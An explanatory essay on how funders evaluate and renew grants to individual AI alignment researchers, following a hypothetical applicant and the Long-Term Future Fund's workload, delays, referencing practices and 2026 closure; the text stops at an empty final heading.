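# How funders evaluate and renew grants to individual researchers

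## How a grant to an individual researcher works

An individual grant is money that a funder pays to a named person, rather than to their employer, for living costs and research. Most scientists know grants as money that a public agency pays to a university, which then pays the scientist. Individual grants tend to be smaller and shorter. They commonly last six to twelve months, whereas an R01, the standard research project grant of the US National Institutes of Health, usually runs for four or five years, after which its holder can compete to renew it.

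*Designing Scientific Grants*, by the economists Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), explains that with research grants of every kind, the funder pays in advance and no contract fixes what the researcher must find, because nobody can describe the result of open-ended work before doing it. This creates two problems. The applicant may know more than the funder about how good the idea is (hidden information), and after paying, the funder cannot fully see how the researcher uses the money (hidden action). Funders can study proposals before paying, and can study results afterwards and take them into account when deciding on the next grant. When the grantee is a university scientist, the university does part of this checking, but nobody except the funder does it for a grant to an individual.

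AI alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, is one field that uses such grants. Some of this research happens outside universities and companies. Evaluators at the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) explained in a public question session that jobs and doctoral places were so competitive that very good candidates missed out, and that some evaluators distrusted the incentives inside established organisations, especially academia. The fund specialised in small early grants and closed in 2026.

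### The application

Nadia, an invented researcher, has a doctorate in physics and finished a mentoring programme in alignment research in December. She wants six months to find out whether a training method that stops a language model from deceiving its users removes the mechanism behind the deception or only hides it. So far she has a notebook of partial results and one blog post. She asks for $34,000, which is $5,000 a month to live on and $4,000 for computing. *I'm leaving AI alignment* gives the same figure for living costs and says it sounds like a lot to a student but not much next to a software developer's pay.

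Writing the application takes her about a day. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, says in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that his applications usually took about a day too. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, asks applicants to its *Career development and transition funding* for a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a half-page budget, a CV and any university transcripts. Astronomers in a survey cited by Carnehl and colleagues spent an average of 116 hours on a grant application.

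Short forms save applicants a lot of work and also change who applies. A researcher has reason to apply when her chance of success times the value of the grant exceeds the value of the time she spends applying. If Nadia values an eight-hour day at $250 and counts the whole $34,000 as gain, a one-day application is worth writing at any chance above 0.7%, while a 116-hour application needs a chance of almost 11%. Long forms therefore deter people who expect to fail. Careful reading has the same effect in a model by Adda and Ottaviani that Carnehl and colleagues describe, because the noisier the evaluation, the less the outcome depends on merit and the more a weak applicant gains by applying. A fund with a short form and hurried readers should therefore expect many applications.

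When Nadia hears back depends on how the fund takes applications. Under rolling applications, people apply at any time and evaluators decide case by case. In a funding round, evaluators collect applications until a deadline and compare them. Rolling applications suit opportunities that arise unpredictably, which is why EA Funds, the programme that housed the Long-Term Future Fund, chose them for the successor it launched in 2026. When its funds still ran rounds, EA Funds explained that rounds take somewhat less effort per application. The Long-Term Future Fund switched from rolling applications back to rounds in early 2025, hoping to reset its funding threshold and give applicants reliable dates. Applications were due by 15 February, answers by 31 March, and most of the money by the end of April. Urgent applicants could use a fast track, but were less likely to be funded.

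Some funders accept applications at any time but decide on them in rounds. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a platform on which donors split the cost of grants. Its application form is always open, but recommendations come out every three months, two months after a deadline. In the first round, an applicant who met the 22 August deadline could expect an answer around 22 October, while an applicant a day late would wait until about 22 January. The platform also has what other funders call regrantors, people who make grants on their own judgement from a budget a funder gives them. Habryka hopes that in later rounds regrantors will get at least part of the money to most successful applicants within one or two weeks.

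Nadia's fund has the same quarterly rhythm, with deadlines at the end of January, April, July and October. She applies in January.

### Evaluation and references

An evaluator reads applications and recommends or decides grants. Some funds call evaluators fund managers. Nadia's evaluator reads her form and her blog post, then writes to two people who know her work. Staff at Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, would send written questions, arrange a call or consult an adviser who knew the subject, depending on the case.

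References carry more weight here than they would for a scientist with a publication list. The Long-Term Future Fund's evaluators thought they were well placed to fund individuals because their wide networks let them quickly gather references on people without a track record. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* describes how the organisers picked about five evaluators for their general reasoning ability and for networks that included applicants and their references. This method is fast and probably better than guessing from a short form, but it disadvantages good applicants whom nobody in the network has met.

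Decision time is the time from a complete application to the funder's yes or no. Coefficient Giving aims for six weeks in its career programme. A full investigation of the kind described in its *Grantmaking Process* typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Much of the delay has ordinary causes, such as a referee who is travelling, an adviser who has not replied, or an evaluator who has deadlines in another job. Nadia gets a yes at the end of March.

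### Legal checks and payment

After the evaluator approves a grant, someone must still decide whether Nadia's research counts as charitable before any money is sent. A charity has to show that its spending serves the public, and EA Funds warned applicants that it could not make a grant that helps a single person without a direct connection to public benefit. Some of the platform's donors can make only charitable grants. Habryka's team judges each individual's case and, if the research qualifies, provides fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing nonprofit takes legal responsibility for the money.

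At Coefficient Giving, the staff who evaluate a grant generally recommend it to a separate body, often an outside foundation, which carries out the legal checks and sends the money. Over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone through. In 2024, the median time to payment was 22 days for both individuals and US nonprofits, compared with 76 days for universities outside the United States.

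That figure suggests that individuals are easy to pay, but the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, written by a departing evaluator, lists grants to individuals among the legally complex ones, many of which took disproportionate time. Both accounts can be right, because a median doesn't show the difficult cases, and a large funder with its own grants team will handle them better than a small one. Habryka has also found it close to impossible to send money to Russia or India.

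Nadia's money arrives at the end of April. She has lived on savings since December, at a cost of $20,000.

### Working without an employer

She works from May to October. A university scientist whose grant runs out often still has a salary, and the university has an office that handles contracts and accounts. A funder who sees the university's name also knows that somebody has already checked the scientist. A researcher at a nonprofit at least has a manager who sees the work every week and can tell the researcher or a funder if it is going badly.

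Nadia has to replace all of this herself. *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes the position as essentially a freelancer's. Its writer paid his own social insurance, took time off to do his accounts and taxes, and had to save for periods with little or no income. In *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher*, another researcher finds it hard to decide when to change direction or whether to finish an old project first, and has nobody to say whether the day's work was enough. *Some advice on independent research* points out that doctoral students and members of industry teams usually have mentors who teach them these skills. An independent researcher has to find another way to correct mistakes.

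Virtual research institutes can fill part of the gap by administering grants for independent researchers for a fee. Participants in the Long-Term Future Fund's question session mentioned the Ronin Institute in the United States and IGDORE in Europe as examples. An institute can also act as the formal employer, which may help with health cover, although the salary still ends with the grant.

### The report and the new application

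The funder may see little of Nadia's work during her six-month grant. Investigators at Coefficient Giving commonly check in with grantees every six months, though they may skip small grants. On that schedule, her grant would end at about the time of the first call. The law often requires individuals to submit a short report, but it may have no bearing on further funding. In *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, a guide for organisations, Coefficient Giving staff explain that they use legally required reports only for compliance, not for renewal decisions.

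A renewal is a further grant to the same person to continue the work, decided after looking at what the last grant produced. Nadia therefore writes a new application. The Long-Term Future Fund promised to evaluate past work in detail at this point and to set a higher bar than the first time. It does so because of hits-based giving, the policy of accepting that most grants will achieve little because a few may achieve a great deal. EA Funds gives the example of a 1% chance of a $100,000 benefit and a 50% chance of a $2,000 benefit. Each has an expected value of $1,000, so a funder who cares only about the average should be indifferent between them. But the long shot is worth $1,000 only while it still has that 1% chance, so a funder who has seen the attempt fail has no reason to pay for it again.

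After six months, it is often unclear whether a grant has failed. Suppose an evaluator thinks that one newcomer in ten will prove to be very good. Suppose also that half of the very good newcomers, and one in ten of the others, produce checkable output within six months, meaning work that an outside evaluator can assess quickly, such as a paper, a proof, code or an experiment. If a newcomer has produced some, the evaluator's estimate that they are very good should rise from 10% to 36%. If they have produced none, it should fall to about 6%. In slow theoretical work, even very good people might have only a 15% chance of producing checkable output in that time. If the chance for the others is still 10%, a lack of output lowers the estimate only from 10% to 9.5%, so the funder learns almost nothing unless someone reads through the researcher's notebook.

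The timing makes this worse, because Nadia must apply by the end of July, halfway through her grant, for new money to arrive by 1 November, when the grant will have run out. Organisations get gentler treatment. In Coefficient Giving's farm animal programme, the standard grant lasts two years and staff aim to begin a renewal at least three months before it ends, which is an eighth of that grant's length but would be half of Nadia's. An organisation they decide to stop funding often gets another year of money to wind down.

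### Funding a person or a project

Evaluators may fund a project because they judge that its question is worth answering and that the plan would answer it. They may instead fund a person, betting on the researcher's potential and reading the plan mostly as evidence of how she thinks.

A case published by Coefficient Giving shows the difference between judging a grant as a project and as support for a person. Bryce Cai received a grant to spend three to six months moving into technical AI safety research, and planned to work through introductory projects. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship, he set the plan aside with the funder's support. He built a set of tests of how well AI agents can use biological design tools, and SecureBio hired him. The grant failed as a project, since he never carried out the plan, but as support for a person it did about as well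 as such a grant can. Funders choose which cases to publish, so this one is an example of success but little evidence of how often it happens. In Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, an evaluator said the main expected benefit of many marginal alignment grants is the chance that the researcher proves surprisingly good, and that the initial work matters less.

The two kinds of grant also end differently. In Coefficient Giving's farm animal programme, one-off project grants to organisations are usually not renewable, because the project is over. A grant to an individual can end well when someone hires them. Adam Gleave, then an evaluator at the Long-Term Future Fund, argued that a funded spell of independent work gives a risky candidate a portfolio to show employers, who are cautious because dismissing people is painful. He was less keen on permanent independent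 work and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. This is awkward for someone with a research agenda, a connected set of problems they expect to work on for years. They need long-term funding, but their first grant may have been meant as a trial.

### How the difficulties feed one another

Throughout these stages, evaluators have little time, decisions are slow, unpublished or speculative work is hard to judge, and the researcher cannot tell whether the grant will be renewed. Nadia faces all four of these difficulties in her second application.

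Nadia applies on 31 July. Habryka tells new evaluators to expect at least 40–50 hours of initial work and then 20–30 hours per round. If Nadia's evaluator has 25 hours for 100 applications, he can spend an average of 15 minutes on each. Her notebook has grown to forty dense pages and would take him five hours to read, a fifth of his time for the round, so he sends it to an adviser. The adviser takes three weeks to find a free afternoon and replies with questions after the round has closed. The application moves to the October round, so the answer will come at the end of December and the money at the end of January.

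Nadia's grant ends on 31 October. She then has a funding gap, the period between the end of one grant and the first payment of the next. At her rate, a three-month gap costs $15,000. She learns of the delay in September, puts the notebook away, and spends the last weeks of her grant on a small experiment that she can write up quickly and an evaluator can understand within 15 minutes. The experiment is competent but has little to do with her question. When the evaluator returns to her application, he finds a clear result on a side issue and no new evidence on what he was unsure about.

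Nadia also applies to four other funds. If other applicants in her position do the same, evaluators have less time for each application. Meanwhile, she looks for work. EA Funds expects that people who cannot get money in time will start a doctorate or take a secure job that may do less good. Nadia accepts a software job in November and withdraws her applications, so the fund that gave her the first $34,000 never learns whether that work would have led to anything.

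## The Long-Term Future Fund: many applications, few evaluator hours

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a pool of donors' money for reducing risks to humanity's long-term future, and came to spend most of it on risks from AI. When Asya Bergal joined in June 2020, the fund had five evaluators and ran three funding rounds a year, with about 50 applications in each. Bergal became chair in February 2021 and stepped down in 2023. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), she describes how applications outgrew the staff and accepts a fair share of the blame for the resulting delays.

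### Applications and hours

In 2020, the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. The average grant size hardly changed, so the fund spent the extra money on nearly eight times as many small grants, and someone had to read, check and pay each one. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. Applications remained high afterwards, with 825 in the eleven months covered by *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024).

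| Period | Applications | Grants approved | Share approved | Total value | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% | $1.3 million | $38,000 |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% | $9.1 million | $35,000 |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 | 19% | $6.3 million | $40,000 |

Evaluators generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week for the fund alongside other jobs. The fund asked for at least five, but Bergal says people worked less in practice. EA Funds, which ran this fund and three others, had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh. In Zhang's September 2023 question session, an evaluator estimated that the fund had around 1.5 full-time-equivalent staff.

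This allows a rough estimate of the time available per application. If a full-time job is 2,000 hours a year, staffing was the same in the year to March 2023, and evaluators spent every hour on applications, they had 3,000 hours for 878 applications, or 3.4 hours each. The evaluators' weekly hours give a similar estimate. The fund had nine evaluators in mid-2023, and nine people working five hours a week for 50 weeks have 2,250 hours, or 2.6 hours per application.

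Some applications need much less time than that. Desk rejections (applications turned away at a glance) made up about a quarter of the total, judging by the acceptance rates Bergal and colleagues give with and without them. If those took no time, 3,000 hours would leave 4.6 hours for each of the others. In that time, the evaluator had to read the application, write to referees, adjust the budget and write a recommendation, and the chair had to look at it again. The same people also had to recruit evaluators, raise money and answer emails. To save time, Bergal stopped requiring detailed public write-ups of grants, and rejected applicants generally got no feedback.

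The fund could have afforded to double its evaluators' hours if it had found people to work them, so money was not the main obstacle. The fundraising appeal *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023) gives the evaluators' pay as $60 an hour and reports that many worked for free. Paying for all 3,000 hours at that rate would have cost $180,000, about 2% of what the fund gave away in the year to March 2023.

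The fund made many grants per person, which could mean that its evaluators were productive or that they were rushing. The evaluator who gave the figure of 1.5 full-time equivalents guessed that one team at Open Philanthropy made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff, or about 50 per person. The Long-Term Future Fund made about 170 per person, though its grants were much smaller.

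### How the delays built up

Bergal's biggest change as chair was to replace the three rounds a year with rolling applications. She still thought in 2023 that this had made the fund much more useful, because it could fund opportunities that other funders missed because of their fixed rounds or narrower programmes. But rolling applications made the work harder to fit around another job. Evaluators had been able to plan for one busy stretch per round, but now each application had its own deadline, and keeping up took steady hours every week. Nobody formally managed the evaluators, so it was hard to count on those hours.

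When applications are accepted on a rolling basis, a small shortfall in evaluator capacity can build into a long queue. Suppose evaluators can decide 80 applications a month and 90 arrive. After six months, 60 applications are waiting, and a new one waits about three weeks before anybody opens it. Evaluators will be tempted to deal with the easy cases first, which makes the hard ones wait longer.

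The chair's check on decisions added a second queue. For most applications, a single evaluator investigated and the chair, Bergal, then looked over the result. Nearly everything therefore had to pass through her, and she also assigned applications and tracked deadlines. She found that the time she spent on an application was roughly inversely proportional to how long its evaluator had been at the fund, so turnover added to her work even when the fund replaced everyone who left. Matt Wage and Helen Toner left during her time there. Adam Gleave, Evan Hubinger and Becca Kagan joined and left, as did several temporary evaluators, mostly because they wanted to put their other work first. Discussion among the evaluators also largely stopped, and Bergal came to think of the fund as a "solitary grantmaking machine".

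The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and so did its Future Fund, a large new source of money for the same kinds of projects. As a result, the Long-Term Future Fund got more applications. Each decision also became harder, because there was less money in the field and mistakes had worse consequences. At least one evaluator was overwhelmed with work on the aftermath.

The fund then ran short of money. On 3 July 2023, it had about $993,000 in reserve and was spending about $1 million a month. Open Philanthropy had supplied around 45% of the fund's money in 2022, but was now moving from fixed grants to matching what small donors gave. The evaluators put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants they considered good enough to fund. They also tried to refer some applicants to other funders, which took more time. Zhang admitted putting fundraising and public communication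 ahead of replying to applicants.

An applicant couldn't tell this kind of delay from neglect. The fund could reject a weak application quickly while a good one waited for donations, even after its evaluator had finished reading it. More evaluator hours would not have shortened that wait, but if the fund had explained the delay by email, the applicant would have known to look for money elsewhere. According to Zhang and colleagues, the fund's threshold for making a grant peaked around September 2023 and fell as donations arrived.

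### Decision times

From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund's median decision time was 29 days. Bergal also gives a mean of 54 days for the fund's whole history, which she calls very unstable. The different periods may explain part of the gap. The rest comes from a few very slow decisions, which raise the mean much more than the median. For example, if nine applicants wait 29 days and one waits 279, the median is 29 days and the mean is 54.

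The median probably also understates the wait for serious applicants. If it includes desk rejections, and all of those went out within 29 days, then a quarter of all applicants got a quick rejection and another quarter got a considered answer within 29 days. The remaining half were all serious applicants who waited longer, so only one serious applicant in three would have heard back within the median time.

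Response times had barely improved by October 2023. *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* (2023), a job advert presented by Zhang, gives a median of 28 days, with a long tail of much slower replies. The August fundraising appeal had set a target of about two weeks for the median and four weeks for 95% of replies, although a footnote gives the target as 90% within three weeks.

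Slow replies matter more for individuals than the median wait does. Nadia, the hypothetical researcher whose living costs are $5,000 a month, would spend $9,000 of her savings during a 54-day wait and more than the full grant she requested during a 279-day wait.

### Complaints from applicants

The fund made the delays worse by promising on its website to answer within eight weeks, and typically within four. In Zhang's question session, one critic pointed out that an average of two months presumably included many easy decisions. The critic said applicants could pass the promised date, send several emails and still wait weeks to learn what was happening. If the fund "can't even get it together on a basic level", the critic wrote, donors who want an alternative to Open Philanthropy should look elsewhere.

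Zhang called this very fair, apologised for the website and suggested that a new chair could start by improving speed. Parikh disagreed, replying that applicants had made similar complaints about Open Philanthropy and other funders in the field, and that this fund had evaluated more than 1,000 applications in 16 months with mostly part-time staff. An experienced nonprofit fundraiser guessed that a two-month response was faster than that of 80% of foundations.

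In another reply, a commenter blamed the growth in applications, which had risen about fivefold in one or two years, and argued that the fund would otherwise have done well on the basics. A different commenter answered that one or two years was long enough to adapt, for example by automating deadline reminders. The fund already had automatic reminders, but Zhang thought that once evaluators had ignored one deadline, they found it easier to ignore the next.

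The critic seems right about the website. Publishing an honest range of decision times takes an afternoon, and neither FTX nor a shortage of alignment experts prevented the fund from doing it. Bergal had already changed the application form to warn that the fund might miss an applicant's deadline and to advise people with urgent requests to apply elsewhere too. The comparison with other foundations is less reassuring than it sounds, because many of them mainly fund organisations, which often have reserves or other donors, while an individual who has left a job to do research may have neither.

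### Part-time experts or full-time staff

The fund chose evaluators who spent most of their time on the kind of work they were funding. Linch and calebp argue that this keeps evaluators in contact with reality, which is important because grantmakers in this field rarely find out whether a decision was right. Similarly, Zhang thought a new chair need not be among the best scientists in a field but should be good enough to follow it quickly, because otherwise mediocre scientists or people with no technical background end up setting its research agenda.

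A former evaluator, commenting on Bergal's essay, thought the fund had been recruiting from too narrow a pool and should be more willing to hire people with more time and less expertise. The existing evaluators had very little time, little training or guidance, and a fair amount of power. The former evaluator had left after FTX collapsed because of duties on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds.

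Bergal agreed that, in theory, expertise should matter less when grants differ little in quality, but her experience had been different. Evaluators whose judgement she trusted less sometimes wanted to reject an application that she thought very good, or missed a serious problem with one they wanted to fund. She couldn't tell from their summaries when this had happened, so she read the full applications herself. If a junior evaluator spends three hours on an application and the chair then spends two hours redoing the work, the fund has gained evaluator hours overall but lost two of the chair's, which are the scarcest.

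SoGive, another small grantmaker, saved expert time by dividing up the work. Junior staff joined calls with applicants and wrote up notes, more experienced generalists reviewed the applications, and experts came in only at key moments. SoGive gave every applicant feedback, and its senior staff rarely wanted to revive an application that a junior had rejected. Someone on the EA Funds side replied that SoGive had about 26 applicants, compared with around 1,000 a year at the Long-Term Future Fund, and doubted that its methods would scale.

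A process that saves experts' time on each application should save more of it when there are more applications, so the number of applicants isn't a convincing objection by itself. The hard part is deciding which applications the experts can safely skip. One commenter suggested that juniors should rate the risk of harm and decide low-risk cases on their own. Parikh responded that quite a few grants that look marginal to some evaluators look harmful to others, particularly the more experienced ones. If so, a junior may not recognise the cases that need a second look. Parikh was still keen to create junior positions if the fund also had more people to manage the juniors.

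Other funders seemed to find evaluators easily. The Future Fund was rumoured to have had between 100 and 200 regrantors and similar advisers, and Manifund, a platform that gives regrantors budgets, had 16. Bergal explained that a regrantor chooses which grants to make and when, while an evaluator at her fund had to work through the applications that came in. She thought the fund could become a group of regrantors, but expected it would then miss good applications that no regrantor picked up. According to one commenter, somebody at Manifund had said that people readily volunteered to be regrantors but were slow to give the money away.

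Much of what went wrong at the fund was administrative. A capable administrator with no knowledge of alignment could have assigned applications, noticed when one was stuck and told its applicant why. Only judging research needed experts. But the fund's job advert for a chair, which offered $120,000 to $240,000 a year, asked for a fairly deep understanding of alignment or another emerging field as well as skill in management, fundraising and meeting deadlines. Few people can do all of that, and those who can have other attractive jobs. Bergal doubted that people doing good research should also take on evaluation, and thought this doubt had made her worse at recruiting them. By the time of the 2024 report, the fund had stopped considering new applicants for the post, Parikh was interim chair and Zhang had joined EA Funds full-time.

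### The case for returning to rounds

In 2023, Bergal listed a return to rounds among the possible remedies. An answer in Zhang's question session said the fund should return to them if it couldn't hire more full-time staff, particularly a chair, within a few months. The fund didn't do so until early 2025.

Rounds suit part-time evaluators, who can plan for the work, and a shared deadline makes it obvious when somebody is late. When money is short, rounds also spare evaluators from guessing whether a better application will arrive next month. But rounds don't give evaluators more time. In 2020, each of the fund's five evaluators would have had about 14 applications per round, or about 48 hours of work at 3.4 hours each. With 878 applications, three rounds and nine evaluators, each would have had about 33 applications and 111 hours of work per round, which is nearly three full-time weeks,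 three times a year, on top of another job.

Rounds can also make applicants wait longer. With three deadlines a year, a person who becomes ready to apply at a random time waits an average of two months for the next deadline before evaluation starts. That alone is longer than the mean decision time of 54 days. The fund's statistics may not include this wait, because the clock starts at submission and people may hold their applications until the deadline. In return, applicants get a date to plan around. A researcher with savings may value that more than a shorter average wait, but it doesn't help somebody who needs an answer in three weeks.

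### Applicants the evaluators already knew

The former evaluator who wanted to hire people with more time also claimed that the lack of hours affected who got funded. Evaluators in a hurry relied on their personal networks and other people's impressions, so applicants they had heard of were much more likely to get a grant. The fund easily found candidates among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and rationalists, an overlapping community interested in reasoning and AI. It was much less likely to notice promising people outside these groups. New organisations with large budgets also took longer to assess, which pushed the fund towards grants to individuals.

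This could happen even if the evaluators had no preference for people like themselves. Suppose an evaluator needs two hours to confidently judge an applicant whose colleagues they know, and six hours to judge a stranger. In 60 hours, the evaluator can assess 30 connected applicants or 10 strangers. If both groups are equally good, assessing only the connected applicants produces three times as many good grants, but no stranger receives one.

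The size of the effect is less clear. The former evaluator's inside account is good evidence that the shortcut existed, but it gives no figures. Zhang's question session included a rough breakdown of about 200 applications, in which 50–60% of applicants had heard of the fund through the effective altruism community. A list of grantees full of community members would therefore be unsurprising even if the evaluators had treated everyone alike. Measuring the bias would require comparing acceptance rates for known and unknown applicants of similar quality.

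### The decision to close

In 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that by then housed EA Funds, tried again to find a full-time leader for the fund. Its job advert, *Head of the Long-Term Future Fund*, describes a relaunch with a new strategy and, by default, a new name. The advert cites the charity's Animal Welfare Fund, which grew from about $3 million to $10 million in a year under full-time leadership. That growth is a good reason to hire someone to raise money and set a strategy, but it doesn't show that full-time staff judge research better.

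In August 2026, the remaining evaluators decided to step back and close the Long-Term Future Fund. According to the closing announcement, donors had trusted these particular people with their money, and the fund's record mostly reflected their judgement, so a new team using the old name would have started with a reputation it hadn't earned. The announcement's writer also gives several reasons for leaving, but notes that the other evaluators might not share all of them.

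Other funders now made many grants of the kind that had been rare in 2017, and the evaluators had other work that they thought would do more good. The writer also doubted that a shortage of evaluator hours was the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well on AI safety. The writer thought the field had a greater need for people who could notice important, neglected ideas and act on them, and that full-time grantmaking was a poor way to become such a person. This view is consistent with the fund's history of delays, because the writer accepted that dedicated staff help greatly with small grants, which were most of what the fund made. More evaluator hours would have made the fund faster, but might not have made its evaluators better at recognising unfashionable ideas.

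Legal work was another reason. Most of the fund's grants fitted comfortably within what its host charity could do, but many of those that most excited the writer did not. These included grants to individuals, companies and work close to politics, which could expose the charity to legal or reputational risk. Over time, the writer began choosing which grants to consider based on what the charity could handle. The writer called this a reasonable trade-off for the charity, but did not want to keep making it.

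Administration had been expensive for years. Linch and calebp put EA Funds' operating costs at about $700,000 for the year before August 2023, most of it for this fund and one other. Between 60% and 80% of the total went to the host charity's operations team for payments, legal work, technology and the like. That is at least $420,000, more than twice what all 3,000 of the fund's evaluator hours would have cost if paid. If a funder hires more evaluators without making small grants easier to pay, applications may be evaluated sooner but then be delayed by legal work.

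Of the roughly $3.7 million left in the fund, the evaluators set aside about $2.8 million for existing applications and similar projects. They planned to distribute most of it through Lightcone Commons, the platform Habryka had started. One commenter approved of this but warned that in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The other $0.9 million was initial funding for a successor at EA Funds, which says it aims to reply quickly and reliably. Applicants still waiting to hear from the old fund did not have to reapply if they had agreed to let it share their forms, and the evaluators promised them an answer either way.

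## How the Long-Term Future Fund judged unpublished research

The Long-Term Future Fund's evaluators had only a few hours per application, so they could seldom work through a researcher's ideas themselves, and many early applicants had no peer-reviewed papers. *April 2019* (2019), the fund's report on 21 grants worth $875,150, explains what the evaluators relied on instead. Oliver Habryka wrote most of the explanations, which are unusually informative because he tried to give the reasons that had actually persuaded him, even when others would have been easier to defend. But they cover only people the evaluators chose to support.

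### What the evaluators knew about four applicants

Alex Turner, a third-year doctoral student in computer science, wanted time off from teaching to work on impact measures, ways to define and limit how much an AI system changes its surroundings. On LessWrong, an online forum that carries a lot of alignment research, he had reviewed the mathematics textbooks he was studying, posted his ideas early and asked for criticism. He had also recently collaborated with DeepMind's safety team. Habryka thought impact measures were very unlikely to lead to much progress on the core problems, and several researchers he had spoken to agreed. Other researchers he trusted were excited, and without their support he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not the full $30,000. He endorsed the way Turner worked and deferred to others on whether the research was promising. He could do this because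 readers of public posts can see how someone learns and responds to criticism, even if they disagree with the conclusions.

Tegan McCaslin had just left AI Impacts, a research group, and asked for $30,000 to study AI forecasting and strategy independently. Habryka had read a little of her research and liked it, but he said he recommended her for other reasons. She had been in the field for several years and people trusted her, so he thought it would take fewer resources to help her find the right place in it than to start with a stranger. He also wanted her to have enough money that she didn't have to take the first job that came along. If she applied again after six months to continue working alone, he would spend much more time reading her research and asking how she chose her questions. So he left most of the judgement of her research until the renewal. This saves time on a first grant,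 but it only works if somebody has time to read the research later and six months is long enough to produce something worth reading.

Connor Flexman received $20,000 to do research with John Salvatier, who was developing ways for experts to pass on their skills. Habryka was more hesitant about this grant than about most others. He shared a house with Flexman, was the grant's main supporter, and had seen no concrete evidence of Flexman's judgement and competence that an outsider could check. He relied on his own and other people's impressions of Flexman, and on a strong recommendation from Salvatier, who had originally asked for money to hire Flexman and so stood to gain a collaborator. Habryka gave the money directly to Flexman so that Flexman could move to other research if the collaboration didn't suit him. He thought the grant was very unlikely to cause harm and that Flexman had a significant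 chance of becoming an excellent generalist researcher.

The Long-Term Future Fund's November report (2020) describes a grant to Lee Sharkey, who had studied neural systems at master's level. He wanted $44,668 for the year before his doctorate to look for ways of monitoring an AI agent's internal processes while it runs. He sent the fund some preliminary work on a related subject. Asya Bergal, who evaluated the grant, found the work interesting and took it as a sign that he could make progress on his own. She also showed his proposal to several AI safety researchers, including specialists in the inner workings of neural networks, who thought the direction was potentially promising. She doubted that the method he had used before would scale.

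Of the four cases, Sharkey's is closest to ordinary scientific review, since the evaluator read a sample of the research and asked specialists about the plan. Flexman's is the furthest from it. The amount of checking also depended on the size of the grant. Habryka felt least confident about Orpheus Lummis, who wanted to study AI safety before a doctorate, and had not looked closely at the positive reviews of Lummis. Habryka accepted this partly because the $10,000 grant was the smallest of the round and was unlikely to do much harm.

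### References and networks

Another evaluator, Alex Zhu, recommended $30,000 each for Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo, who were all trying to clarify basic concepts in AI safety. In each case, his reasons were that the research direction was promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with the applicant. Zhu had co-founded a company with Srinivasan. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit, also recommended Girardo. MIRI staff would assess the quality of all three men's work.

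A conversation is a reasonable way to test unpublished ideas, because the evaluator can ask about things the application form leaves out. But nobody else can check the result, and an evaluator who has often talked with an applicant may have come to share the applicant's mistakes. Having MIRI assess the work was a sensible precaution, although the assessment came after the grant was made.

After the fund announced its August 2019 grants, a reader pointed out in *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a public discussion with the evaluators, that most recent recipients of independent AI safety grants had little or no online presence. The reader would have picked people who wrote interesting posts on LessWrong, such as John Wentworth and Evan Hubinger, who later became an evaluator at the fund. The reply was that such people rarely applied, and that some of the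 grantees had come from Zhu's networking. Another participant, who had applied unsuccessfully in the previous round, had put little effort into the form, had no public posts at the time and knew hardly anybody who could act as a referee. They guessed that people who write online may be slightly more isolated, because those with colleagues can get feedback in conversation. If so, some of the researchers with the most public evidence have the fewest references, though the participant doubted that the effect was large.

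Habryka resisted the idea that applicants needed to know an evaluator. He had never interacted directly with about six of the 14 grantees he wrote about in April 2019. But somebody on the team usually had an indirect connection to an applicant, and references from trusted people carried a lot of weight. One applicant came with a recommendation from the economist Tyler Cowen, who runs his own grant programme. Habryka counted it in the applicant's favour but gave it less weight because he didn't know how freely Cowen recommended people.

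The value of a reference depends on knowing how readily the referee recommends people. Suppose one applicant in ten is very good, and a referee recommends 90% of the very good ones and 30% of the rest. A recommendation then raises the chance that an applicant is very good from 10% to 25%. If the referee recommends 90% of everybody, the chance stays at 10%. The two letters may look identical, and only an evaluator who knows the referee can tell them apart. An evaluator with a good network can therefore learn something useful from a two-line email, while an equally good applicant with an unfamiliar referee gains almost nothing.

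Habryka also admitted that he had turned down some applicants with good plans because he did not have time to assess them. He thought this probably explained why the grants went disproportionately to people the team had already come across. This supports the former evaluator's later complaint that hurried colleagues favoured familiar names.

The fund had safeguards against favouritism. Evaluators noted possible conflicts of interest in a shared spreadsheet, colleagues decided whether the conflicted evaluator should withdraw from voting, and any evaluator could veto a grant. If a conflicted vote affected the result, the fund described the conflict in its public report, as it did for Flexman. These rules limit what an evaluator can do for a housemate, but they don't help a stranger without a referee. Hiding applicants' names would treat both alike, but evaluators would have to discard the references.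 The Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement expressed the hope that people could still apply to its successor without an introduction. Strangers could apply to the fund, but lacking a reference still put them at a disadvantage.

### Scores and the comparison with a threshold grant

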